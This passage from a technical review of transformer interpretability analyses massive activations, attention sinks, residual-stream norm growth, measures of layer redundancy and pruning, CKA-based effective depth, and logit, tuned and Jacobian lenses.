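Causal attention lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the token at position 0 can attend only to itself. An attention block therefore applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map moves it toward s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of vocabulary entries developed massive activations when placed at position 0. Causal attention may also explain why Skean and colleagues found dips in models that predict the next item, since these models typically use it.

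Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, attribute massive activations to one layer in each model, such as layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. In that layer, the normalization before the MLP block has large gains on coordinates where the first token is strong, and the MLP block then amplifies the token much more. The token's norm and direction stay almost constant through the following layers and hardly vary between inputs. But Qwen2.5-7B has two blocks that write massive activations, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to remove writes in several layers of Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B to eliminate the drop in entropy.

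Normalization links massive activations to attention sinks. When a token has massive activations, dividing its vector by its norm leaves a few large coordinates and the rest near zero. The result is nearly the same in every prompt, so the token's key is also nearly the same, and a head can learn queries that match it by default. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama-2-7B, the first token's norm and the attention it receives both jump at around layer 2.

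Sinks can also form without massive activations. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, studied 50 prompts in a Qwen3 model, where the extreme activation always appeared at layer 6. The sink formed at layer 7 for 40 prompts, but at layer 3 for the other 10.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models give each attention head a learned way to attend to nothing, but position 0 still develops massive activations and the entropy still dips. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can also receive substantial attention despite a learned sink. Other models use full attention in only some layers and a less compute-intensive linear version elsewhere. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) found isolated activation spikes just before the full-attention layers, which merged into a plateau when full-attention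 layers were more frequent. Entropy in these models may therefore dip several times.

### Whether the compression has a function

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues believe the compression is useful. In their account, the first fifth or so of the layers mixes information between tokens. Massive activations then create attention sinks, which limit further mixing. They also compress the representations into a few directions that hold high-level context. In roughly the last 15% of layers, the norms become more equal and attention focuses on specific tokens to refine the prediction.

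The claim about mixing is plausible. Position 0 contributes almost nothing to the output of a head that attends to it, so a head that attends mostly to position 0 moves little information between the other tokens. The claim about compression is weaker, because a long vector at position 0 lowers the entropy of the whole matrix without bringing the other tokens any closer together. To support it, researchers would have to show that a matrix of only the ordinary tokens also has low entropy in these layers.

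Training experiments also suggest that a model does not need extreme values at position 0. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different normalization schemes on 100 billion tokens each. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are, and lower perplexity is better.

| Normalization | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
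| Extra normalization of each write | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Extra normalization of each write, with only queries and keys normalized at the attention input | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| A bounded function applied to each coordinate | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

The models with much smaller activations predicted text at least as well and kept their attention sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not measure entropy, so it may still have dipped somewhat. Still, these results count against the idea that a model needs one dominant token in its middle layers to work well.

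Evidence also suggests that the singular values reflect more than the size of one activation. Yang and Song compared prompts at the same layer of the same model and predicted whether a sink would form at the next layer. Adding summaries of the singular values to an attention-based predictor raised its average precision from 0.857 to 0.913, and simple measures of extreme activations did not account for most of this gain. But they studied layers before the sink forms, where position 0 often does not yet dominate the matrix, so the entropy could still mostly reflect position 0 once the massive activation is present.

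## The apparent redundancy of later layers

Several measurements suggest that the later layers of a transformer do less than the earlier ones. In some models, the later layers' writes are small relative to the residual stream, skipping these layers has limited effects, and activations barely change from one to the next. Some researchers conclude that many of these layers are redundant. Norm growth accounts for part of this evidence, however, because a write of a given length changes a long vector proportionally less than a short one.

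### Relative write size in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues measured relative write size at each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, using ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. In each layer, the attention block adds a write a to the stream h, and the MLP block then adds a write m to the result. They calculated three ratios:

- ‖a + m‖ / ‖h‖ for the whole layer
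- ‖a‖ / ‖h‖ for the attention block
- ‖m‖ / ‖h + a‖ for the MLP block

The contributions were fairly steady in the first half of the network and dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention. They rose again in the last few layers.

Growth in the stream's norm explains a gradual decline in relative write size, but not a sharp drop. If each layer adds one write of the same length, at right angles to everything before it, the relative write size falls only from about 16% at layer 40 to 11% at layer 80. For norm growth alone to halve the ratio within a few layers, the norm would have to double over those layers, which would take large writes. The drop therefore means that the writes stop growing in proportion to the stream. Depth-dependent rescaling would not remove the drop, so the late writes really are small relative to the stream.

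The ratio of write size to stream size still depends on what makes up the stream's norm. Suppose 90% of the squared norm comes from an offset that all tokens share. The token-specific part, which distinguishes one token from another, is then 32% as long as the whole stream. A write that is 10% as long as the stream and contains none of the offset is 32% as long as the token-specific part. A growing offset could therefore lower the relative write size even if the writes change the token-specific part as much as before.

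Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each write and the stream. It was near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It turned positive again around the middle, where the relative write size drops. They interpret a cosine of zero as adding a new feature, a negative cosine as erasing existing features, and a positive cosine as strengthening them. They caution that features may overlap, and that a write can add a new feature while erasing an old one, in which case the cosine reflects only the erasure.

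An offset also complicates this interpretation. If it supplies most of the stream's norm, the sign of the cosine mainly indicates whether a block writes along the offset or against it, which need not involve any feature of the input. The part of a write parallel to the stream also changes only the stream's length, and normalization removes that change from the input to later blocks.

The drop also appears in Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters, but the relative size of late writes is more stable in the Qwen3 models. According to Csordás and colleagues, Qwen3-32B uses all its layers, and its early layers matter less than its late ones.

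### The effect of skipping a layer

To test what each layer contributes, Csordás and colleagues skipped it by passing its input on unchanged. They then compared every later layer's write w with its write w′ after the skip:

relative change = ‖w − w′‖ / ‖w‖

They used the largest change over all tokens and prompts, since a layer might matter only occasionally. They also measured the change in the model's output probabilities. In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to a randomly chosen token and measured the effects on the tokens after it.

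| Quantity measured | Effect of skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|
| Later layers' writes, all tokens | Weaker than for the first half |
| Predictions, all tokens | About as strong as for the first half |
| Later layers' writes, following tokens only | Almost none, except for a few layers near the top |
| Predictions, following tokens only | Much weaker than for the first half |

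Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token and computes little that later tokens use.

Skipping a layer has little effect on later writes partly because the layer's own write is small relative to the stream. Removing it barely changes the stream's direction, so the next block receives almost the same normalized input. This result is therefore not independent of the first measurement.

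Later layers can strongly affect predictions even when their writes are small relative to the stream they join, because the output depends on each write's share of the final stream. Suppose the norm grows by 4.5% per layer, and the relative write size falls from 30% at layer 20 to 15% at layer 60. The later write is still about 2.9 times as long as the earlier one. If no later block cancels either write, the later write's share of the final stream is also about 2.9 times as large.

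The effect of skipping a layer on following tokens must shrink with depth in any transformer, because a write at one token can reach other tokens only through attention in later layers. Skipping the last layer therefore cannot affect following tokens. But layer 45 still has 35 attention blocks above it, so the shrinking number of later layers cannot explain an abrupt change in the middle. The test on following tokens is therefore the best evidence that the two halves of the network perform different functions. However, it uses only ten problems, and one extreme token can determine each maximum.

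Skipping a layer also changes the norm of the residual stream. *Prune&Comp* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B increases the size of the activations, by more than 70% in the most extreme early layer. Without that layer, the stream's norm is too small, but later blocks still add vectors of about the usual length, so they change the stream's direction too much.

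Chen and colleagues correct this by multiplying the stream by the average growth of the missing layers. They build the factor into the embeddings and the output matrices of all layers before the gap. This is similar to Mazaheri's rescaling, but it stops at the gap. With five layers of Llama 3 8B removed, their method lowered average perplexity on three text collections from 28.7 to 14.6, compared with 8.5 for the full model. Some of the gain comes from reassessing the layers after each removal, which can change the choice of layers to remove. Since the stream grows most in early layers, skipping layers without this correction probably exaggerates the importance of early layers relative to late ones.

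### Larger models and harder problems

Csordás and colleagues tested whether models use their late layers more when a problem needs more steps, using mathematics problems of increasing difficulty and questions that require a growing number of facts. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by the layer's effect on later tokens, and found no shift toward later layers. Yet among 132 base models, deeper ones performed better, even after accounting for width.

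*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended this work to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It located the layer at which the cosine similarity between the write and the residual stream turns from negative to positive. It also used two logit-lens criteria for where the lens's output approaches the model's final prediction. The table gives the results for base models on GSM8K as a share of total depth.

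| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | Lens criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 61% | 82% and 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 43% | 86% and 89% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 65% | 85% and 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 73% | 91% and 94% |

Hu and colleagues describe the share as stable across sizes. They also found that it was not consistently higher in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning, or on competition mathematics than on easier tasks. They infer that the reasoning models benefit from longer text, not from deeper computation per token.

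These results count against a large shift in depth, but the measures are too rough to rule out a moderate one. The criteria disagree widely for the same model. One of them placed the change in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at layer 1 on GSM8K and at layer 24 on competition problems. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this instability. The cosine's sign change might also stay in place because it reflects an offset that all inputs share, in which case a problem's difficulty would hardly affect it.

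### How far back later blocks need to read

Another way to study dependence between layers is to limit what each block can read. In an exploratory experiment on the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, each block received only the sum of the writes from the previous k layers, where k is the layer horizon. The loss was nearly 9 with a very short horizon and approached the model's normal value of 3.14 with a long one. It fell fastest between horizons of 10 and 25 layers.

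Norm growth makes it likely that blocks have a limited horizon. A block with a horizon of k layers does not use the content that was already in the stream k layers earlier. At GPT-2 XL's growth rate of 4.5% per layer, the vector holding that older content is 64% as long as the current stream for a horizon of 10, but only 33% as long for a horizon of 25. Rescaling the stream by a different factor at each depth leaves these proportions unchanged, so the dilution of old content is real.

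But a longer horizon also restricts fewer blocks. With a horizon of 25, roughly the first half of GPT-2 XL's blocks can still read almost everything that earlier blocks wrote, so the loss would improve even if late blocks depended on old content just as much. A fairer comparison would restrict the same layers each time, for example only those from layer 20 onward, and try horizons of up to 20.

### Why neighboring layers look almost identical

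The cosine similarity between a layer's input and output is often close to 1. For a write at right angles to the stream, with relative write size r, it is:

cos(h, h + w) = 1 / √(1 + r²)

A write 10% as long as the stream therefore gives a cosine of 0.995, whatever information the write contains. The last column of the table assumes ten layers in a row, each with a write orthogonal to everything already in the stream.

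| Relative write size | Cosine with the next layer | Cosine with the stream ten layers later |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.981 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.958 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.894 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.707 | 0.03 |

Gahtan and colleagues, averaging their measurements over the tokens of each passage, found a mean relative write size of 54% in the 12-layer Pythia-160M, 37% in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B and 18% in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. If these writes were perpendicular to the residual stream, the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output would be about 0.88, 0.94 and 0.98. Deeper models can therefore look more redundant simply because each layer makes a smaller relative change.

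A shared offset raises the cosine further. If an unchanged offset makes up 90% of each vector's squared norm before and after a layer, the cosine between the two is still 0.9 even when the layer replaces the rest of the vector with a perpendicular component. Csordás and colleagues attribute the very high cosines between neighboring layers of Llama 3.1 70B to anisotropy.

*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu et al., 2024) shows that the cosine between a layer's input and output also approaches 1 with depth in untrained pre-norm transformers. In these models, the norm of the residual stream grows as the square root of depth. If each layer adds a vector of the same length, perpendicular to the stream, the cosine is about 0.95 after 10 layers and 0.99 after 80. The paper treats this as a reason to expect redundancy in deep layers. But the pattern appears before the layers have learned anything, so a high cosine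 alone is weak evidence about how much a trained layer contributes.

### Pruning by cosine similarity

Pruning means removing parts of a trained model to make it smaller or faster. Men and colleagues prune the layers with the lowest Block Influence, which is 1 minus the mean cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) explains that dot products and Euclidean distances would bias the ranking of layers because activations grow with depth, which makes dot products larger in deep layers and Euclidean distances smaller in early ones. Cosine similarity removes this effect of scale, and *Ghosted Layers* (2026) still uses it as the default way to choose which layers to remove.

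Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, instead removed a run of consecutive layers, choosing the run whose input and output had the smallest angle between them at the last token. They then trained the model briefly to repair the damage. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the Llama 2 models kept most of their accuracy until about half of their layers were gone, then fell to chance. The same drop came at about 35% of layers for Mistral-7B and 20% for Qwen models.

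Other measures deteriorated much sooner. As Gromov and colleagues removed layers, the loss on ordinary web text rose steadily, even after repair. Scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, fell with any amount of pruning. The same contrast appears when the nine layers with the lowest Block Influence are removed from Llama 2 7B. In the table, the first three rows are from Men and colleagues and the last is from Chen and colleagues.

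| Test | All 32 layers | 23 layers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| HellaSwag | 71.3% | 53.0% |
| Summarizing news articles (XSum score) | 19.4 | 0.7 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 5.5 | 35.7 |

The claim that a quarter or half of the layers are redundant therefore applies mainly to multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to rank a few options. Gahtan and colleagues removed layers with low Block Influence from eight models without repairing the models afterward. The models could lose at most two layers, and in some cases none, while keeping perplexity within 10% of its original value. The limit was two even for the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B.

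The details of the similarity measure may not matter much for late layers. Gromov and colleagues got nearly the same results by removing layers from the end, except the last one, and then fine-tuning the model to repair the damage. This simpler method needed the fine-tuning to work, so its success also reflects how well the remaining layers can adapt.

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) compared each layer's cosine score with the accuracy lost when that layer alone was removed. The comparison covered ten datasets and the middle 28 layers of three models. The correlation between the score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Removing layers with higher scores tended to lower accuracy more, but the score explained only 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation. Layer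 16 of OLMo had a very low score, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average.

Hinostroza and colleagues also prove that the score can fail completely. For any set of distinct labeled inputs, there is a transformer that classifies all of them correctly but misclassifies all of them when its lowest-scoring layer is removed. The construction combines a tiny write that later layers amplify with large writes in coordinates that do not affect the output.

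Their ranking comparison is weaker evidence against the cosine score than it looks. The score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, but an error of one place counts as wrong, and a random ranking of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time. By their own criterion, the error was substantial in 53.6% of cases.

A layer's importance also depends on the task. Without layer 14, OLMo lost about 41% of its accuracy on a mathematics dataset but only about 1% on a programming dataset, although its cosine scores were similar across datasets. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose which layers to remove by measuring how much accuracy each removal lost, Llama 3 8B stayed above 75% on HellaSwag with 22% of its layers missing. Some of the fragility that Gromov and colleagues found on this test therefore came from removing the wrong layers. The accuracy-based method has an advantage, though, because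 it selects layers using training examples from the same task.

### Linear fits between neighboring layers

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, tested whether a single matrix can predict one layer's activations from those of the layer before. They stacked the activations of the two layers into matrices X and Y, subtracted the means and divided each matrix by its overall size. The score is based on Procrustes analysis, a method for aligning two sets of points, but allows any linear map A instead of only rotations:

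linearity = 1 − min over A of ‖XA − Y‖²

In models such as GPT-2, Llama and OPT, a linear function of the residual stream at layer l can explain about 99% of the variance at layer l + 1. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted layer l and tried to predict only what the next layer added to the stream, this share fell considerably. They attribute the high original score partly to the small size of these additions.

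The score is hard to interpret without knowing how large the writes are relative to the stream. Suppose the writes are 10% as large as the stream, after mean subtraction, and no linear map can predict any part of them. Using the identity matrix for A leaves only the writes unexplained, and they make up 0.01/1.01 of the output variance. The score is therefore 0.99 even though the blocks are entirely nonlinear. If the writes were 30% as large as the stream, the same blocks would score only 0.92, and a score of 0.99 would mean that a linear map can predict about 88% of the writes' variance.

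A massive activation can have the same effect. In the earlier example with 99 tokens of norm 25 and one of norm 3,000, the difference between position 0 and the other tokens accounts for about 99.3% of the variance. If it persists into the next layer, a map that reproduces only this difference scores about 0.99. Excluding position 0 avoids this.

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that they could remove a few of the most linear layers, or replace them with linear maps, with little loss in performance. This is better evidence that those layers compute something simple than their linearity scores are. But another of their experiments is evidence against treating similar layers as redundant. They trained small models with a penalty that pushed the cosine similarity between neighboring layers toward 1. The average score on a set of language tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1 in a 650-million-parameter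 model and from 41.1 to 42.8 in a 150-million-parameter one. The layers became more similar in direction, but their linearity scores fell.

### Centered kernel alignment and effective depth

Cosine similarity between layers makes sense only if a coordinate keeps its meaning from one layer to the next, which the residual connection encourages. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does not need this. It compares how two layers arrange the same set of inputs. Let H and H′ be the activations at two layers, with one row per input and the mean of each column subtracted:

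CKA(H, H′) = ‖H′ᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ · ‖H′ᵀH′‖)

The norm of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Equivalently, CKA is the cosine similarity between two lists, one per layer, of the dot products between all pairs of inputs. It ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if either layer is rotated or multiplied by a constant. Subtracting the mean removes a shared offset, but high-variance directions still dominate, since a direction with ten times the variance of another counts about 100 times as much.

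*Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) reports that CKA and cosine similarity follow similar trends in residual networks. In a nine-layer network without residual connections, trained on handwritten digits, CKA matched neither cosine similarity nor how well each layer classified the digits.

Gahtan and colleagues combined the CKA values of all pairs of layers into one number, the effective depth. (Hu and colleagues use this name for the layer at which their measurements change.) If ρ(k) is the average CKA of layers that are k apart in a model with L layers, then:

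D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)), summed from k = 1 to L − 1

D equals 1 divided by the average CKA over all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. It ranges from 1, if all layers arrange the inputs identically, to the number of layers L, if no two layers have anything in common.

### The reference value for unrelated writes

Even when every layer writes something entirely new, effective depth stays below 2. Suppose all writes vary equally across inputs and are uncorrelated between layers. The stream at layer j is then the sum of j such writes, and at an earlier layer i it contains the first i of them. Their CKA is i/j, so layers 31 and 32 have a CKA of 0.97 and layers 16 and 32 have one of 0.5. Averaging over all pairs gives (L + 1)/(2L), and therefore:

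D = 2L / (L + 1)

For 32 layers this is 1.94, and for 80 layers 1.98. An effective depth of 2 in an 80-layer model is therefore what one would expect if no layer duplicated another's computation, not evidence that nearly all the layers are wasted. The gap, the percentage by which a model falls below this reference, is more informative.

Gahtan and colleagues measured this gap in the normalization tests described earlier, using 10,000 passages of educational web text. The table gives the results for six of the 16 models. A negative value means the model is above the reference.

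| Model | Effective depth | Gap, uncorrected | Only position 1 | Each token scaled to length 1 | Top component removed | Top three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.42 | 26.2% | 14.1% | 41.8% | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.15 | 40.6% | 34.5% | 41.1% | 36.4% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.47 | 24.1% | 41.0% | 41.3% | 38.6% | 35.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.54 | 20.8% | 33.4% | 42.0% | 34.8% | 33.0% |
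| Gemma-3-12B | 2.30 | −17.6% | 41.6% | 34.4% | 31.4% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.34 | 31.8% | 16.4% | 44.3% | 38.4% | 35.2% |

Without correction, the gap seems to depend on the model family, at about 40% in OLMo-2 but only 21% to 24% in Llama and Mistral. Scaling each token's vector to length 1 removes most of this difference and puts the gap between 30% and 45% in all 16 models. Much of the original difference therefore probably comes from position 0, whose norm is extreme in Llama and Mistral but not in OLMo-2.

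After correction, a gap of roughly a third or more remains in most models. To find the source of the uncorrected gap, Gahtan and colleagues changed the assumptions behind the reference. The gap persisted when they used the measured sizes of the writes instead of equal ones. When they also included the measured similarity between writes, the reference dropped below the actual effective depth in every model. The gap therefore comes mainly from layers whose writes vary across inputs in similar ways.

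### Why low effective depth does not show unused layers

Correlated writes can still be useful. Several layers might each add evidence for the same answer, so that their writes are similar but the prediction depends on all of them. CKA also does not detect rotation. A layer that rotated the stream would have a CKA of 1 with the layer before it, even though the next block's fixed weights would extract quite different features from the rotated stream.

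Effective depth is also similar in untrained models. Gahtan and colleagues found that it was about 1.1 for Llama-3.1-8B with random weights and 1.5 after training, and they found almost no difference for OLMo-2-7B. Most of the apparent redundancy is therefore present before training.

They also trained small 12-layer models, multiplying the stream by a factor before adding each write. A factor of 0.75 left effective depth almost unchanged. Factors of 0.5 and 0.25 raised it from about 1.1 to 1.5 and 3.2 respectively, but these were the models that failed to learn more than how often each character occurs.

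Effective depth also does not help to identify which layers a model can do without. Removing two layers of Llama-3.1-8B chosen by Block Influence raised its perplexity from 4.6 to 5.8. When Gahtan and colleagues instead chose two layers by their individual effect on effective depth, perplexity rose to 662.

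## Reading predictions from intermediate layers with lenses

Cosine similarity and CKA measure how much activations change between layers, but not what the change means for the model's output. Lenses are meant to show this by converting activations into vocabulary scores. The three main lenses all apply the model's own final normalization, which removes the scale of the residual stream. Their layer-by-layer curves can still depend on offsets, dominant coordinates and how the researcher scores the output.

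### Three lenses

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. With W_U for the model's output matrix, its formula is:

logit lens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · norm(h(l)))

Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. In a pre-norm model, these are the probabilities the network would output if all later blocks added nothing to the residual stream (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). The lens assumes that a direction represents the same thing at layer l as at the output.

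Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, drop this assumption and train a correction for each layer. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, write the correction as a matrix W(l) and a constant vector b(l), called the bias:

tuned lens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · norm(h(l) + W(l)h(l) + b(l)))

Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution p and the lens's distribution q. This divergence is KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v)), summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

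The Jacobian lens comes from researchers at Anthropic, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It uses the average effect of a small change at layer l on the final stream:

J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Jacobian lens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(l)h(l)))

The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onward. The lens therefore ranks tokens that the activation makes the model more likely to write at the current position or later. If J(l) is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens.

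The lenses can give very different readings of the same computation. In one prompt that Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model had to work out "Mars" before it could answer "red". The Jacobian lens's top token changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red" as depth increased. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but produced meaningless fragments before 58% depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onward.

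Across six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the Jacobian lens recovered that step most often and the tuned lens least often. But the tuned lens predicted the final output best at every depth, and through most of the network the Jacobian lens predicted it worse than even the logit lens. Agreement with the final output is therefore a poor way to judge which lens best reveals intermediate steps.

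### What the final normalizer removes and leaves

Multiplying the stream at layer l by a constant a does not affect the logit lens or the Jacobian lens, because the normalizer cancels constant factors in both h(l) and J(l). When Mazaheri rescaled Qwen3.5-9B, the concept's percentile rank under the Jacobian lens changed by at most 0.000004 across 18 layers.

The tuned lens behaves differently, because its bias does not scale with the stream:

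a · (h(l) + W(l)h(l)) + b(l)

If a is 10, the bias has only a tenth of its former influence. Multiplying b(l) by 10 restores the original readout, and refitting the lens can find this solution, though a short training run might not. If every layer is trained with the same number of steps and the same step size, the bias could remain too small at layers where the residual stream has a large norm. This would be another way norm growth affects a layer-wise curve.

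The tuned lens's bias matters most in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the network, the lens's matrix left activations almost unchanged. Without the bias, its readouts nearly matched those of the logit lens. Its advantage in those layers came from the bias, which is the same for every input, so a tuned-lens curve that starts close to the final output is weak evidence that the model has begun to compute its answer.

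However, the bias cannot explain early confidence on particular prompts. Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens became very confident at early layers of Pythia 12B once the model had processed "It was the best of times", the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. They take this as a sign of memorization.

Normalization also does not remove changes in direction between layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance of activations differs more between layers that are farther apart. The final normalizer's learned gain adds to the mismatch because training adjusts it to the last layer's stream, but all three lenses apply it to earlier layers too.

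Outlier dimensions can also distort logit lens readings. Suppose a stream has 4,096 coordinates, of which 4,095 have size 1 and one has size 100. Its root mean square is about 1.86, so RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 0.54. If late blocks cancel the large value, the ordinary coordinates have size 1 after normalization at the output. The logit lens therefore makes the earlier layer look less certain, even if the ordinary coordinates were identical before normalization.

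The large coordinate also adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, which can push the same tokens up the ranking in every prompt. A small gain on that coordinate reduces this amount but cannot undo the shrinkage, because RMSNorm divides by the root mean square before applying the gain.

Position 0 affects lenses less than it affects matrix-based entropy, because the normalizer gives every token about the same length and one position therefore cannot dominate an average of ranks. Position 0 can still influence the lens's fit, and the published code for the Jacobian lens skips the first 16 positions of each prompt. Gurnee and colleagues found that leaving out the first several tokens brought no meaningful improvement. This makes sense if those tokens have very large norms. A block's response to a small change is inversely proportional to the norm, so the Jacobian at such a token is close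 to the identity and contributes little to the average.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens is biased toward directions in which small changes grow across layers and have consistent effects across positions and contexts. These directions can hold any share of the variance in the activations. Because the size of J(l) depends on the scale of the stream, Ostrow and colleagues divide the growth along a direction by the average for random directions at the same layer, which cancels the scale.

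### The layer where the answer appears

Researchers often plot when a lens's top token or distribution matches the model's final output. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for a copying task in five Pythia models. The prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated tokens and then A B C again, and the model has to predict D. The logit lens's output converged between 61% and 90% of the way through the network, later for rare tokens than for common ones.

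Reporting only the layer where a model's prediction converges can hide earlier changes of answer. Sandmann and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a 15-layer transformer that chooses chess moves, and used a lens to read a move from every layer. On an internal rating scale, playing strength rose from 351 at the input to 993 after layer 5, stayed near that level until layer 10, and then climbed to 2,268 at the output. In many puzzles, the lens gave the correct move at a middle layer, but the model's final move was wrong.

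Some such cases would occur by chance, because a puzzle counts as found if any layer has the right move, and more layers mean more chances of a match. Chance is an unlikely explanation for most of them, for two reasons. For their main set of 8,648 puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues required the full model to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later winning moves. They also found that late layers increasingly favor safe play, and that steering the network against this preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. A study of when an answer appears should therefore report both the first layer that has it and the last layer at which the top answer changes.

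### Divergence from the final output

Another curve shows the KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the final layer's. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) compares six pretrained models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, with their instruction-tuned versions on the same text, using both the logit lens and the tuned lens. It concludes that predictions settle in later layers in the instruction-tuned models.

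KL divergence depends on confidence as well as ranking. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and an intermediate layer gives the top one a probability of 88% (a logit margin of 2). The table shows KL(p(l) ‖ p(L)), which *The Convergence Gap* uses, for three final distributions that also rank that token first.

| Final logit margin | Final probability of the top token | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
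| 2 | 88% | 0 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.13 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.35 |

A model with a more confident final output can therefore seem to converge later even if its intermediate predictions are the same. To control for this, *The Convergence Gap* also matches tokens from the two versions by the confidence, entropy and top-two margin of the final output. Matching cannot remove differences at the intermediate layer. For example, if instruction tuning enlarged an outlier dimension there, the logit lens would give a flatter distribution and a larger divergence.

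The divergence also depends on its direction. With a final margin of 4, the reverse divergence KL(p(L) ‖ p(l)), which the tuned lens minimizes, is 0.07 instead of 0.13. Two studies that plot "KL to the output" may therefore have curves of different heights and shapes.

### The band of readable layers

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to divide the network into three parts. Between about layer 38 and layer 92, on their scale of 0 to 100, the lens gives abstract concepts that persist over several tokens. They call this band a workspace, after a theory of consciousness in neuroscience. Before it, the readouts are mostly noise, and after it they match the next token. Several measurements place the boundaries at similar depths:

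- The lens's top tokens rarely include the model's actual next token in early layers. They do so more often once the band begins, and much more often in the last few layers.
- The distribution of lens scores has almost no extreme values in the first third of the network. They become common near the start of the band and less so at its end.
- Nearby positions share a top token more often than chance inside the band, but not much more often before or after it.
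- The vectors that the lens assigns to vocabulary tokens occupy few dimensions early on and many more from the start of the band.

Rescaling a layer does not change any of these measurements. But they all depend on the Jacobian lens, so their agreement does not rule out the possibility that the lens works badly in early layers, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

Norm growth could contribute to poor early readouts. A small change at an early layer reaches the output both directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later blocks write to the stream. If those later writes are much longer, the indirect part can be far larger than the original change. J(l) then mostly reflects the few directions to which later blocks respond strongly. This would fit the low number of dimensions in early layers and the finding that the Jacobian lens's vectors there are nearly orthogonal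 to the logit lens's. Rescaling does not remove the effect, because it multiplies both parts equally.

An experiment without the lens gives better evidence that something changes near layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors, varying one country's share from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved along the line from one pure country to the other. In earlier layers, this position followed the mixture smoothly. From about layer 38, it stayed near one end as the mixture changed, then switched abruptly to the other.

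Scale and offset do not affect this measurement, because the unit at each layer is the distance between the two pure activations, and subtracting one activation from another removes anything they share. The experiment therefore supports the lower boundary of the band. It shows that the model has not yet settled on one interpretation in earlier layers, but not that those layers lack readable concepts.

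### Which writes get the credit

Researchers also want to know which block produced a prediction. Because a pre-norm model's final stream is a running sum, the final logit of a token y is a sum too, with one term for the starting vector and one for each write:

logit(y) = Σ (write · w(y)) / RMS(h(L))

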